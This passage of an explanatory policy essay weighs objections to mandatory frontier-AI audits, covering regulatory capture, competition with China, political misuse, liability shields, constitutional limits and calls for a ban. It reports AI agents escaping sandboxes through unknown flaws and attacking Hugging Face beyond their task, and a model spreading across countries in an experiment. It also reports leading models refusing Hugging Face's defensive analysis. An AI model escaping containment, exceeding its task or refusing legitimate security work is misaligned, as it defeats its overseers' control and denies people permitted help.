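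High audit thresholds protect small companies but exempt some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. The model that spread across four countries in Palisade's experiment had only 27 billion weights. Governments could test such models at public expense, which would spare small developers the fixed cost of an audit.

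A company can also gain from a law in ways unrelated to the cost of audits. Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan covered how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it covered tests, thresholds or assessors. Lawmakers can also weaken a bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that amendments to SB 53 gave companies with less than $500 million in revenue a lighter reporting duty. The amendments also helped large companies by cutting the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

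Some people who favour regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei's answer was that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judged that the company's leaders were not faking their fears. That may well be true, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their own company, so the clauses are more useful to examine. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's June framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not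 shop for a lenient one. That system would have restricted Anthropic itself. The draft that leaked in October did not even require evaluators to have a licence.

### International competition

Americans who want less regulation often say it would help the country keep up with China, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. The Trump administration has used the same argument against international rules, although The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suggests that the administration's position may be softening as frontier models begin to exploit real security flaws. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone benefits if everyone slows down, but whoever slows down alone risks falling behind.

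How much an audit slows a developer depends on whether development has to stop for it. Suppose an American developer is five months ahead of its Chinese rival, roughly the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and both need six months to build each new generation of models. If the American developer had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, it would lose three months of its lead per generation and fall behind during the second. An audit that ran alongside development might delay it by a few days. The objection that American developers would lose their lead to China is therefore much stronger against Amodei's proposed waiting period than against audits.

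Amodei accepts that the race matters, but he has also accepted some delay. In November, he wrote that the world "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This suggests that a leading developer thought it could wait six weeks without losing the race, though one company's choice does not show that a whole country could do the same.

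If a national law required audits, no American company could gain an advantage over another by skipping them, but other countries could still gain one by not imposing the same limits. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, but this is weak evidence that it would match American limits on training.

Security audits would protect a country's lead by making it less likely that a foreign government steals a model's weights, a theft that would immediately end the developer's advantage over that country. A lead is also worth much less if the main threat is a system that nobody can control rather than a rival with better weapons, because such a system would probably harm its own builders as well.

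### Political misuse

A government that can inspect AI companies and stop their models could punish a company it dislikes or favour one whose leaders support it. It could also press a developer to change what its models tell people about politics. Secret criteria make this easier, because neither the company nor the public can tell whether officials applied them fairly.

Events in 2026 support this objection. Bloomberg's editors, in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished, complain that the White House held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June "without public explanation". The administration was still keeping its testing framework secret in November. The government had also quarrelled with Anthropic before. Albergotti describes how Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused one of the company's founders in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable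 rules.

None of this shows that officials acted against Anthropic for political reasons, and they may have had good evidence of danger. But while the criteria are secret, officials cannot convincingly show that they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

Opaque restrictions can also harm security. Bloomberg's editors point out that Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model after leading American models refused its requests. The editors would give defenders broad access to the best models for finding and fixing flaws, and put tighter limits on features such as unsupervised internet access.

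Supporters of an audit law can reply that the government did all this without one. Voting down the current bills would still leave officials with export controls, which they have already used with little explanation. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a prompt hearing before a judge. It could also bar examiners from considering the political views a model expresses, much as Senator Kelly's plan excludes content moderation.

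But a law would give a hostile administration things it does not have now, including permanent examiners inside the companies and detailed files on how their models work. Two kinds of design would reduce this risk. Illinois requires outside audits but, as Akerman explains, does not decide which models or outputs are good or bad. That leaves less room for favouritism, though it also means the audit law gives the state no direct way to stop a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments should share the power to appoint and remove the board that oversees auditors, so that no single government could control it. Congress might be reluctant to give foreign governments that role.

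Some people who worry about abuse of power still support regulation. For example, through the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh called for safeguards on internal use. Such safeguards should also cover the government's own use of AI.

### Scepticism about the threat

"I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said of fears about AI in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The incidents of 2026 offer sceptics some evidence. Bloomberg's editors call them "human failures all around" and point out that OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards. OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's usual set-up also showed that a model without its safeguards is a poor guide to how often the public product would attack other systems.

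But bad test design does not explain everything. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and some attacked Hugging Face knowing that this was outside their task. Better sandboxes may not contain more capable models, either. Scribner quotes Anthropic's warning that such models make fewer mistakes but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

Experts disagree widely about how much harm AI could cause. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. His estimate is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result, and no experiment can produce a reliable figure for something that has never happened.

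People can support audits without accepting an estimate anywhere near Hubinger's, because inspection could be worthwhile even if the only risk is accidents short of catastrophe. A full system of inspection might cost $75 million a year, the rough figure for 150 staff. If the worst plausible accident would cost $10 billion, inspection would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that accident by 0.75 percentage points. For a $1 trillion accident, the required reduction is only 0.0075 percentage points. These calculations leave out delays and the companies' own costs, which could be larger than the inspectors' salaries.

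Bloomberg's editors similarly think that "reasonable rules", such as outside audits of security and test environments, confidential incident reports and clearer liability, can manage the problem. If human failures caused the incidents, someone should check for such failures before the next test. Scepticism about rogue AI is a better argument against emergency powers to shut down half the internet than against audits.

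### False confidence and legal shields

An official pass could make people less careful. Suppose 10 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and auditors catch seven of them without failing any safe ones. Three of the 93 models that pass are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the audit. But if customers give an approved model four times as much access to their systems, and the possible damage grows in proportion, the expected damage will be higher than without audits.

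Many buyers will notice only that a model passed, even if the audit report states the audit's limits, so a regulator might forbid companies from advertising a pass without stating what the audit covered.

Passing an audit could also protect the developer in court. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as creating "an immunity shield".

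There is a case for some protection from lawsuits. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents it as an incentive for developers to document a genuine effort to meet independent standards, and as a possible alternative to heavier regulation. A company that might lose a lawsuit whatever it did would have less reason to pay for an audit.

Brundage and colleagues think giving developers broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They find the argument for protection strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented. The kind of audit also matters. Under a 2026 version of SB 813, covered audits include both checks of a system's compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". If a developer could earn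 immunity through a compliance check, it would be rewarded for obeying the law.

A court could instead treat a good audit as evidence of care, and let the injured person show that the auditor missed something or that the developer ignored a warning. This would preserve developers' incentive to do well in audits while still allowing injured people to sue.

Sacks argues that product liability, rather than official approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December. The threat of lawsuits can make companies careful without anyone having to define a safe model in advance. But courts usually act after the damage, a judgment cannot bring back escaped copies, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. Liability and audits work better together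 than either would alone, because victims would need evidence of what the developer knew, which audit records could provide.

### Constitutional limits and trade secrets

In the United States, a company could challenge an audit law as compelled speech, an unreasonable search, or a seizure of its property. Courts have not ruled on these questions for frontier AI, but older cases suggest what the difficulties would be.

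The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. A requirement to report how much computing power a model used looks fairly similar, though it does not concern advertising. A requirement to publish an opinion on whether a model might cause a catastrophe is harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law that requires companies to give their sensitive judgements to a regulator in confidence would be easier to defend than one that makes companies publish them.

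Blocking a release raises a different free speech problem. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are numbers that people can't read this way, so the same reasoning may not apply. If it does, an order against publishing weights would be harder to defend than an order to suspend an online service.

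The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished for refusing. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but it might not add AI to the list. Congress could avoid much of the problem by giving developers a quick hearing, perhaps within 48 hours, before they had to hand over disputed records. In an emergency, an inspector could secure the records first and read them after the hearing.

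Trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide company compensation if it disclosed secret data after promising to keep the data confidential. The company had a much weaker claim over data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI audit law should therefore specify from the start what regulators may share and with whom. This would clarify the legal position, though it would not prevent leaks.

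These cases give Congress reasons to draft legislation carefully, but none suggests that it is barred from requiring audits. Publication requirements and bans on releasing model weights are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, while confidential inspections subject to judicial review are probably the least.

### The case for prohibition

Other critics think audits are too weak. An audit, like a building inspection, checks whether something is safe to use and accepts that someone may build it. For a system far more capable than people, audits could replace the question of whether anyone should build it with a question about paperwork. Shutdown plans are also least likely to work against systems capable enough to need them.

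On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, called on-site inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps" but said they were not enough. He endorsed a call by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. The ban in Sanders's bill, by contrast, would be permanent.

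Some of the strongest evidence for this side comes from the companies. VandeHei and Allen quote a November memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system might "be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models entirely. If a system's own makers doubt that anyone could control it, certifying that they followed their procedures provides little reassurance.

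Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits in medicine and science, fears that authoritarian states would continue development, and believes that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. His company would lose most of its business under a ban, which is a reason to discount his confidence somewhat, but his point about other countries does not depend on his motives. Altman and Brockman suggest a middle course, in which developers would adopt shared limits on how capable their systems may become and prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

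A ban on superintelligence would also need inspectors, to check that no company was secretly training a forbidden system. They would rely on much the same chip records and site visits as auditors. Lawmakers would also have to define superintelligence in a way that let inspectors recognise such a system before it existed. Supporters of a ban and supporters of audits could therefore build the same inspectorate now, while disagreeing about what it should do when it finds a very capable system.

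Audits could still give AI development unearned legitimacy. Companies will cite them as proof that development is under control, and politicians may lose interest in stricter measures. This criticism would be fair if no audit result could stop development. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by deciding in advance which findings would halt it altogether.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

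Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. The first Illinois audits will show how much auditors charge and whether smaller companies can afford it. Developers could repeat the 2026 tests in a properly sealed environment, with ordinary safeguards on, and count how often agents try to get out. Researchers could check whether customers give a model more access after it passes an audit. Negotiating may be the only way to find out whether China would accept matching limits.

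Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent might still disagree about whether new medicines justify that risk, particularly as most of the people exposed to it never consented. They might also disagree about whether to fear a powerful company or a powerful government more, and about who should bear the consequences of a mistake while the evidence is incomplete.

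People often present an objection to government power as a disagreement about how dangerous the models are. If agents began to escape from well-built sandboxes during ordinary use, someone who opposes audits because the danger seems tiny ought to change their mind. But someone who believes that no government should be able to switch off a private company's product could accept that evidence and still vote against a bill granting that power.
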